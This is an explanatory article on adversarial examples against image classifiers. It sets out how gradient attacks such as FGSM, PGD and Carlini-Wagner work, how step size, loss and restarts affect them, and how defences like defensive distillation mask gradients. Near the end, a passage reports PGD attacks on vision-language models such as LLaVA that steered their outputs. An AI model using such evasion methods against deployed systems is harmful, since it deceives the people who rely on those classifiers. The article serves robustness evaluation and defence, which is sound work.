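# Adversarial examples: how gradient attacks work, how defences obstruct them, and why those defences get broken

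## Adversarial examples and what a defence claims

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier may label a photograph of a panda correctly, then label it as something else after pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness, and somebody often stands to gain from their errors.

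A defence changes the classifier, its training or its handling of inputs to try to remove the weakness. Researchers have published many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests. Often the defence had disrupted the calculation that attackers use to search for adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves.

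Adversarial examples also matter outside security, because a deliberate search for the worst case may find faults that random testing is likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

### From an image to a loss

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers: one per pixel for a greyscale picture, three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It combines them with a large set of internal numbers, its weights, and puts out one score for each class. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

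pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier gives an image logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier did on this image. It is −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class, so the loss is about 0.41 if the image shows a cat and about 2.41 if it shows a ship.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

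An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry for the red value of some pixel means a little more red there would raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the training gradient, also computes this one efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If the attacker shifts all the pixel values slightly in the directions that raise the loss, the probability of "cat" falls, and "dog" may overtake it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the shift in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) makes it in many small ones.

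### Distance and budget

Write x for the original image, y for its true label and c(x) for the label that the classifier gives. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

c(x′) ≠ y and D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Some authors also require that the classifier labelled the original correctly. The condition on distance stands in for the idea that the picture still shows the same thing, since otherwise an attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of a ship.

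For images D is usually a norm of the difference δ = x′ − x. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).

The most common budget is ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range and the budget allows eight steps either way. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while a red value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11 because values can't go below 0. The attack can change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to this amount at the same time. Some papers write this budget as 0.031.

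Researchers run most of their tests on a few public image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values each. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Without any attack, the standard networks used in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) correctly labelled 99.3% of test images from MNIST, 95% from CIFAR-10 and 78% from ImageNet.

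*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, set the budgets that many later papers follow: 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change one pixel value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

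Neither norm matches human sight very well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, though a viewer sees no difference. Conversely, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that changes of 8/255 are big enough for even simple detection programs to catch nearly all of them. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets are a limited model of real threats. They defend the budgets as exact, and argue that a classifier which fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. That seems a fair defence of the budgets as a test, though passing the test doesn't make a classifier safe to deploy.

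### The first reports and the loss landscape

Two groups published attacks of this kind in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient of a classifier's "malicious" score to lower that score for harmful PDF files, with a limit on how many keywords they could add to each file. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear classifier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and caused the image network AlexNet to misclassify a range of pictures, all previously labelled correctly, as "ostrich".

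Szegedy and colleagues found changes to MNIST images, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, that brought a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. An attacker therefore has to search for changes that work, and whether the search succeeds depends on the shape of the loss surface.

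Fix the weights and treat every possible image as a point, with 784 coordinates for an MNIST digit. Give each point a height equal to the attack objective, the quantity that the attacker minimises. For an attacker who wants any wrong answer, this is the negative of the loss on the true label, so the attacker goes downhill as the classifier does worse. The resulting surface is the loss landscape. (Many papers describe the same search as maximising the loss, in which case their peaks are valleys here. The phrase "loss landscape" can also mean a surface over the weights, which matters for training and is a separate thing.)

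Gradient descent on this surface uses only the local slope. It can end in a local minimum, a point where no small step lowers the objective although lower points exist elsewhere within the budget. It can also stall where the surface is nearly flat, because a gradient close to zero gives no usable direction. Biggio and colleagues ran into this in their first experiments. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the other classifiers, but this was largely because the search was poor. The networks' score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. Adding a term to the objective that steered the search towards legitimate files kept it from stalling, and many more files evaded detection.

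### Threat models

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For images, the budget limits what the attacker may do. The limit may be different in other fields. For example, a malware author can change a program as much as they like, provided it still does its damage.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 categories are similar, and getting a German shepherd labelled a Doberman proves little. Targeted attacks are harder, so a defence makes a stronger claim if it says it is robust to untargeted ones.

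The most common way to make a defence's task easier has been to limit what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and knows exactly how the defence works. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and observe outputs, or must work on a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should assume the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

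Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that white-box attackers exist outside laboratories, since anyone with that much access to a deployed system could change its answer directly. This is a reasonable objection to white-box attacks as a real-world threat, but a weaker one to their use as a test, because a classifier that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less, but not necessarily the reverse.

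### A claim that a test can refute

Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, under full white-box access, as an example of a well-specified claim. This specifies the accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, but a reader also needs to know the dataset. Without the budget, the claim is either trivially false, because unlimited changes defeat any classifier, or too vague to refute.

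An attacker must also keep to the terms of a defence's claim in order to break it. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, adversarial examples that are small under the ℓ∞ norm but exceed 1.5 under ℓ2 do not break that claim, though they may show that the defence has little practical use.

Papers normally report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a given attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Their CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 84.22% and a robust accuracy of 49.43% against an attack of 20 gradient steps at 8/255. Some papers instead report the attack success rate,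 which is the share of correctly labelled images that the classifier mislabels once they are attacked. Here that is 41.31%, the 34.79 points lost divided by 84.22.

A single adversarial example does not refute an empirical claim of this kind, as Jung and Szyller point out, because the figure already allows for failures. To refute a claim of 90% on a test set of 10,000 images, an attacker must raise the number of wrong answers above 1,000, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack. A certified defence, by contrast, comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the output for a given image, so one counterexample within that budget shows that the proof or its implementation contains an error.

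Ideally, we would measure the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change, but there are too many changes to check. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings, so a single image has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. Croce and colleagues note that computing the share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known.

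Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images it turns into adversarial examples, each of which is a proven failure. The remaining images may have no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have been too weak to find one, and the score is the same in both cases. The robust accuracy in a paper is thus an upper bound on the true figure, and it can only stay the same or fall when a stronger attack's failures are added to those already found. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares evaluating a defence to proving a theorem, because the evaluator has to rule out every possible attacker, and a mistaken argument is much easier to write than a correct one.

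Robust accuracy measured with an attack can be much higher than the true figure. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a different attack gave one adversarially trained MNIST classifier a robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points lower than PGD did. Certificates give a lower bound on the true figure, since every image with a valid proof is safe within its perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues left certificates out of their ranking because these bounds are often far below the true value, particularly for models not trained with certification in mind.

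## Computing an adversarial example by following the gradient

Most evaluations of robust accuracy begin with one of a few standard gradient attacks. These differ mainly in how they use the gradient of the loss to alter the input so that the model predicts a different label.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating the loss as if it were linear near the image. Write L for the loss and g for its gradient at the image x. For a small change δ,

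L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every |δᵢ| stays at or below ε. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately: the best δᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

followed by clipping, so that every value stays between 0 and 1. A value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because the ℓ∞ norm charges nothing extra for moving it. An ℓ2 budget is shared between all the values, so there the best single step follows the gradient itself: δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

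A linear classifier shows why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose it computes a score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its weights have an average size of 0.05, and a picture of a cat scores 2, which makes the probability 0.88. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes push the score the same way, and together they shift it by

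3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

The score drops to −2.8 and the probability to about 0.06. (This ignores values so close to 0 or 1 that they can't move the full distance.)

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of values. For weights of equal size, it is √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.09, and the probability stays between about 0.87 and 0.89. The aligned change produces a shift 55 times as large as the random one, although no pixel moves any further. This fits the earlier MNIST result, in which a network still classified about half of the digits correctly under heavy random noise.

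Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. For logistic regression, the kind of classifier in the example above, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging change. Their model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. They also tried training with random noise as a defence, but a network trained on digits with ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

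Neural networks are not linear, but FGSM often works on them too. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it to cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. Researchers disagree about how linear the networks are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) split networks into the regions on which they are exactly linear, and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions. It also found more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and concluded that this refuted the linear explanation. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to an adversarial example and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.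 Both findings can be true, since a curve made of many short straight pieces can run close to a single straight line.

The linear approximation misses some attacks. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that point against the gradient at the original image, so the approximation predicts that they lower the loss.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

PGD takes smaller steps than FGSM and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow a slope that bends. The usual ℓ∞ version works like this:

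1. Pick a random starting point among the images within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a fixed step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the limit, and clip everything to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of steps.
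6. Start again from a new random point, as often as the computing budget allows. The image counts as broken if any run changes its label.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)))

where Π is the projection. Take the earlier red value of 120, which may range from 112 to 128, and a step size of 2. If the value starts at 125 and its slope stays positive, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection returns to 128. If the slope later turns negative, the value comes back down to 126. FGSM has no way to make that correction.

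Two pixel values are enough to show what the random start adds. Let the margin be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. Suppose the margin near some image is

0.5 − a − 4b²

where a and b are the changes to the two values, each limited to 0.3. At the original image the slope is −1 in a and 0 in b. One full step of 0.3 therefore moves a to 0.3, leaves b alone and stops at a margin of 0.2, with the label unchanged. More steps from the same start do no better, because the slope in b is −8b, which is zero everywhere on the line b = 0.

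If the attack starts from (0, 0.05) instead, the margin's slope in b is −0.4, so signed steps of 0.1 increase both values. The steps pass through (0.1, 0.15) and (0.2, 0.25), and the projection stops the third at (0.3, 0.3). The margin falls from 0.49 to 0.31, then to 0.05, then to −0.16, which is a misclassification. A single step of 0.3 from the same start would have reached the same corner, so the attack succeeds here because of the random start rather than the repeated steps. A start at b = −0.05 ends at (0.3, −0.3), a different point with the same margin.

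### What 100,000 restarts found

One run of PGD might stop at a low local maximum of the loss while a much higher one exists elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this with ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers. The runs ended at different points. In a related measurement, the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the changes from the original image to each end point were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point.

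The loss landscape of an ordinary model therefore has many local optima, but with nearly equal loss. An attacker who gets stuck in one loses little, so following the gradient works better here than its reputation on such surfaces suggests. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They noted that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist, since random restarts would probably miss them. One reason to take this caveat seriously is that another attack beat PGD by more than 22 points on the adversarially trained MNIST classifier mentioned earlier. The experiment also doesn't cover models deliberately altered to make the search harder.

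Runs with similar final losses can also disagree about the label, if the image ends up close to the boundary between two classes. The results of Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained MNIST network (ε = 0.3) show the effect of extra runs:

| Attack | Starts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
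| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss within it. The attack by Carlini and Wagner instead looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. "The label must be t" is a yes-or-no condition with no useful slope, so they replaced it with a function f that is zero or negative when the classifier answers t, and minimised

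D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

Here D is the distance, and the constant c sets how much weight the label gets against the distance. The version of f that they settled on uses the logits z directly:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, and the target is dog, then f is 1. It falls to 0 when dog's logit equals cat's. Setting κ above 0 makes the search continue until the target's logit leads by κ, so the classifier labels the resulting adversarial example with more confidence.

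If c is too small, the search barely changes the original image, and if it is too large, the first steps move towards the target label without keeping the change small. In tests on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. When they compared candidate objectives, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target.

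Clipping pixel values after every step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. The ℓ2 version of the attack avoids clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w. It can also start from several random points close to the original image, for the same reason that PGD does.

The ℓ∞ norm needs different treatment because it measures only the largest change. When gradient descent reduces that change, another becomes the largest, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

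The result is a distance for each image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. On undefended networks, with a random wrong label as the target, the ℓ2 attack succeeded on every image tested. The average distance was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, where the common ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Targeted FGSM succeeded on only 42% and 51% of the images respectively, even with any ε allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a repeated version of FGSM did nearly as well as the new attack on CIFAR-10 (0.014 against 0.013), so the new attack's extra computation brings less benefit there.

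### Choosing the loss

Most PGD attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the classifier is very confident. This gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, and the weights approach zero as the true class's probability approaches 1. If the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 110, each of the other probabilities is at most about 10⁻⁴⁸. That is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores zero, the computed gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant causes this without changing any of the classifier's predictions.

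Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD failed, but dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

Computing the loss from the logits avoids the problem. The Carlini–Wagner loss for an untargeted attack is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, and its slope doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. The loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all three logits are multiplied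 by a thousand.

The choice of loss matters a good deal. Croce and Hein ran several versions of PGD on 43 defended models. The version that was most often the strongest left the models with an average accuracy of 54.84% using cross-entropy, 50.42% using the Carlini–Wagner loss and 50.47% using DLR. On individual models, the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. Trying a logit-based loss alongside cross-entropy seems clearly worthwhile, since it requires no other change to the attack.

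Probabilities make a poor objective. Carlini and Wagner tried three objectives that compare or threshold probabilities, and with random targets these succeeded on only 44% to 55% of MNIST images, while the logit difference always succeeded. The target's probability is almost flat around the original image, so the search needs a huge c to make progress, averaging a million for one of these objectives. Once the slope steepens, such a large c makes the distance term negligible.

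### Choosing the step size

A PGD run can move each value by at most the step size times the number of steps. If that product is below ε, a run that starts at the original image can't reach the edge of the allowed range, which FGSM reaches in one step. From a random start, a value may have to move as far as 2ε to cross the whole range. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, a total of 0.4, but the range was up to 0.6 wide. This may partly explain why 100 steps did better.

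One common rule sets α to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps together can cross the allowed range with some distance left for changes of direction. *The Shape of Events* (2026) used this rule with ten steps to compare image classifiers, and the accuracy of all of them collapsed at budgets above 1/255.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM against classifiers on both of its network-security datasets. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased, and overtook FGSM at 0.05 and above. Too small a step also limits how far PGD can move an image, although the paper treats the effect as peculiar to normalised tabular data.

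Steps can also be too large. At α = 2ε, every value with a nonzero slope jumps to one end of its range at each step, so the attack only visits corners and can't settle on a point between them. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to the step size, and chose it at random as an alternative to restarting that takes less computation.

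Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size as it runs. The user sets only the number of steps. APGD begins with steps of 2ε to explore widely, and mixes some of the previous movement into each new one. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size on either of two conditions:

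- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size alone, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the best point found so far and continues from there. The long first stretch gives it time to find a promising region, and the later halvings let it search that region more closely.

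With the same number of steps, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models when all used cross-entropy, and on 35 when all used DLR. Its average gains over the fixed-step version that was most often best were modest. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.84% to 54.00% with cross-entropy and from 50.47% to 48.53% with DLR. Most of the models on which APGD did worse had misleading gradients, and on those the crude fixed steps of 2ε worked better.

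### Choosing the number of steps and restarts

More steps help until the loss levels off. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. But using many steps doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Croce and Hein ran PGD with a fixed step size for 1,000 steps, and in most runs the loss stopped rising after a few steps, below the level that APGD reached. The loss kept rising only when the steps were extremely small, and even then it ended no higher.

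Restarts can strengthen an attack when extra steps barely help. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reported that increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered its CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. The smaller sample could explain part of the gap, but a drop of this size is consistent with the MNIST table above.

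That evaluation needed up to 100,000 gradient computations per image, so a fair comparison has to give each attack the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (2024) sets the same maximum number of passes through the model for every attack. It also found bugs that kept many published attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all. An evaluator should therefore first try an attack on an undefended model, where it ought to succeed nearly every time.

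### Measurements on recent vision models

Weak settings still produce misleading figures. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other systems to use. They trained a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet categories on top of each encoder, then ran PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and five starts at each of two step sizes. They counted an image as surviving if its true class still outscored the class that had ranked second before the attack.

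For the encoder ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived a 10-step attack, but only 8.4% survived 200 steps. Another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, lost 2.0 points between the two tests, while 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20. The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict the size of this loss (the rank correlation was −0.006). The loss had a rank correlation of 0.811 with how much further the 10-step attack had lowered the margin than a single step had, relative to the slope at the original image. This suggests that an attack still gaining a lot from its extra steps has not finished.

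The longer attack took about 41 GPU-hours instead of about 2, so it is understandable to want to stop early. Four encoders trained for robustness did no worse against 200 steps than against 10, though the perturbation budget was small.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists 61.7% accuracy for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L network under 100 steps of PGD at the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. The network's accuracy was 60.1% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that includes APGD. For a model of this kind, a long PGD run is almost as strong a test as AutoAttack.

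Restarts also help attacks on newer architectures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its attacks on vision transformers and CLIP models with three random starts per image. The success rates rose, but the comparison between the architectures did not change.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on two models that answer questions about pictures. At 8/255, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B fell only from 87.4% to 79.0%. The attack, which used 5 to 30 steps depending on the budget, was probably too weak. Even at 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the picture entirely, the model scored 51.4%, although some of the questions may be answerable without the picture. The other model, Llama 3.2 Vision, scored 33.0% at 8/255 and 37.4% at 128/255,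 even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. Fox and colleagues also cite earlier PGD attacks on a different LLaVA model, with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255, which made the model do what the attacker chose more than 80% of the time.

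## How a defence can mislead the gradient and leave the weakness in place

A defence can make PGD fail in two ways. Suppose the nearest misclassified version of a cat picture lies 3/255 away, inside the usual budget of 8/255. Training might push the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, out to 10/255, so that no adversarial example remains within the budget. Alternatively, the defence might leave the boundary at 3/255 and change the gradient, so that it points elsewhere or is zero. The evaluator counts the image as robust in both cases. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) draws the second case as an arrow that has turned away from a boundary that hasn't moved.

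Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist near an input but the model's gradient does not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design rather than being learned in training. They examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

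### Gradients broken by design

Athalye and colleagues describe three effects. One is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defence has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so the slope there is zero and backpropagation gives the attacker no useful gradient. But the attacker can still raise 118 to 126, which rounds to 128, so a change of 8 to the pixel becomes a change of 16 in the classifier's input.

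Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each input, such as resizing the image by a random amount. Suppose the slope for one pixel value is normally distributed over these choices, with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 10. A single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time, but averaging 100 draws raises this to 84%. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is based on this averaging.

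Randomness does not always hide the gradient, though. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that choose among three networks at random. When the three had the same architecture and ordinary training, plain PGD brought accuracy down to 1–2%, because the same changes fooled all of them. They then used three different architectures, each adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. PGD left the random mixture with 64% accuracy, but the three networks averaged only 30% when attacked separately. A version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over the random choices brought the mixture down to 29%.

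Vanishing and exploding gradients tend to arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the passes together. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it survives, and if each doubles it, the result is about 10¹⁵ times too large. (Other defences, such as k-winners-take-all and trapdoors, add local minima on purpose.)

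### Saturation and defensive distillation

The cross-entropy gradient also vanishes when a classifier is very confident, and two classes are enough to show how fast it shrinks. Let m be the true class's logit minus the other one. The true class's probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

∇L = −(1 − p) · ∇m

The direction of the gradient comes from ∇m, and 1 − p affects only its size. The value of 1 − p is about 0.12 for a logit gap of 2 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a gap of 20. For a gap of 200 it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

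Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which class the model predicts, so every adversarial example still works. It can still stop a gradient attack from finding them, because it turns a gap of 2 between the top two logits into a gap of 200. At a gap of 20, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny, but PGD with signed steps still works because it uses only the gradient's sign. At a gap of 200, the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and has no sign for PGD to use.

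This happened in defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides each logit by T before exponentiating it. A high temperature gives more even probabilities. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
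2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

A soft label might give a badly written 7 a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected that learning from such labels would make the second network fit its training images less tightly and react less to small changes.

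Their tests seemed to support this. They used a targeted attack that makes large changes to at most 112 pixel values per image. At a temperature of 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped FGSM.

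Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients. For the distilled network, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network less sensitive to its input. With hindsight, it looks more like a sign that the gradients were becoming too small for their software to represent, since it used 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴⁰ is close to the smallest positive value possible in that format.

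Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained the effect in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature drops to 1. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and to 482 in a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the training temperature again before computing the gradient, and made two small changes to how the attack picks pixels. The attack then produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of the MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels in each.

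The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, with 45 pixels changed. They warned that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks. The stronger attacks from their later paper allow a better one. These succeeded on every image, with or without distillation, and Carlini and Wagner reported the average change that each needed to produce a random wrong label:

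| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
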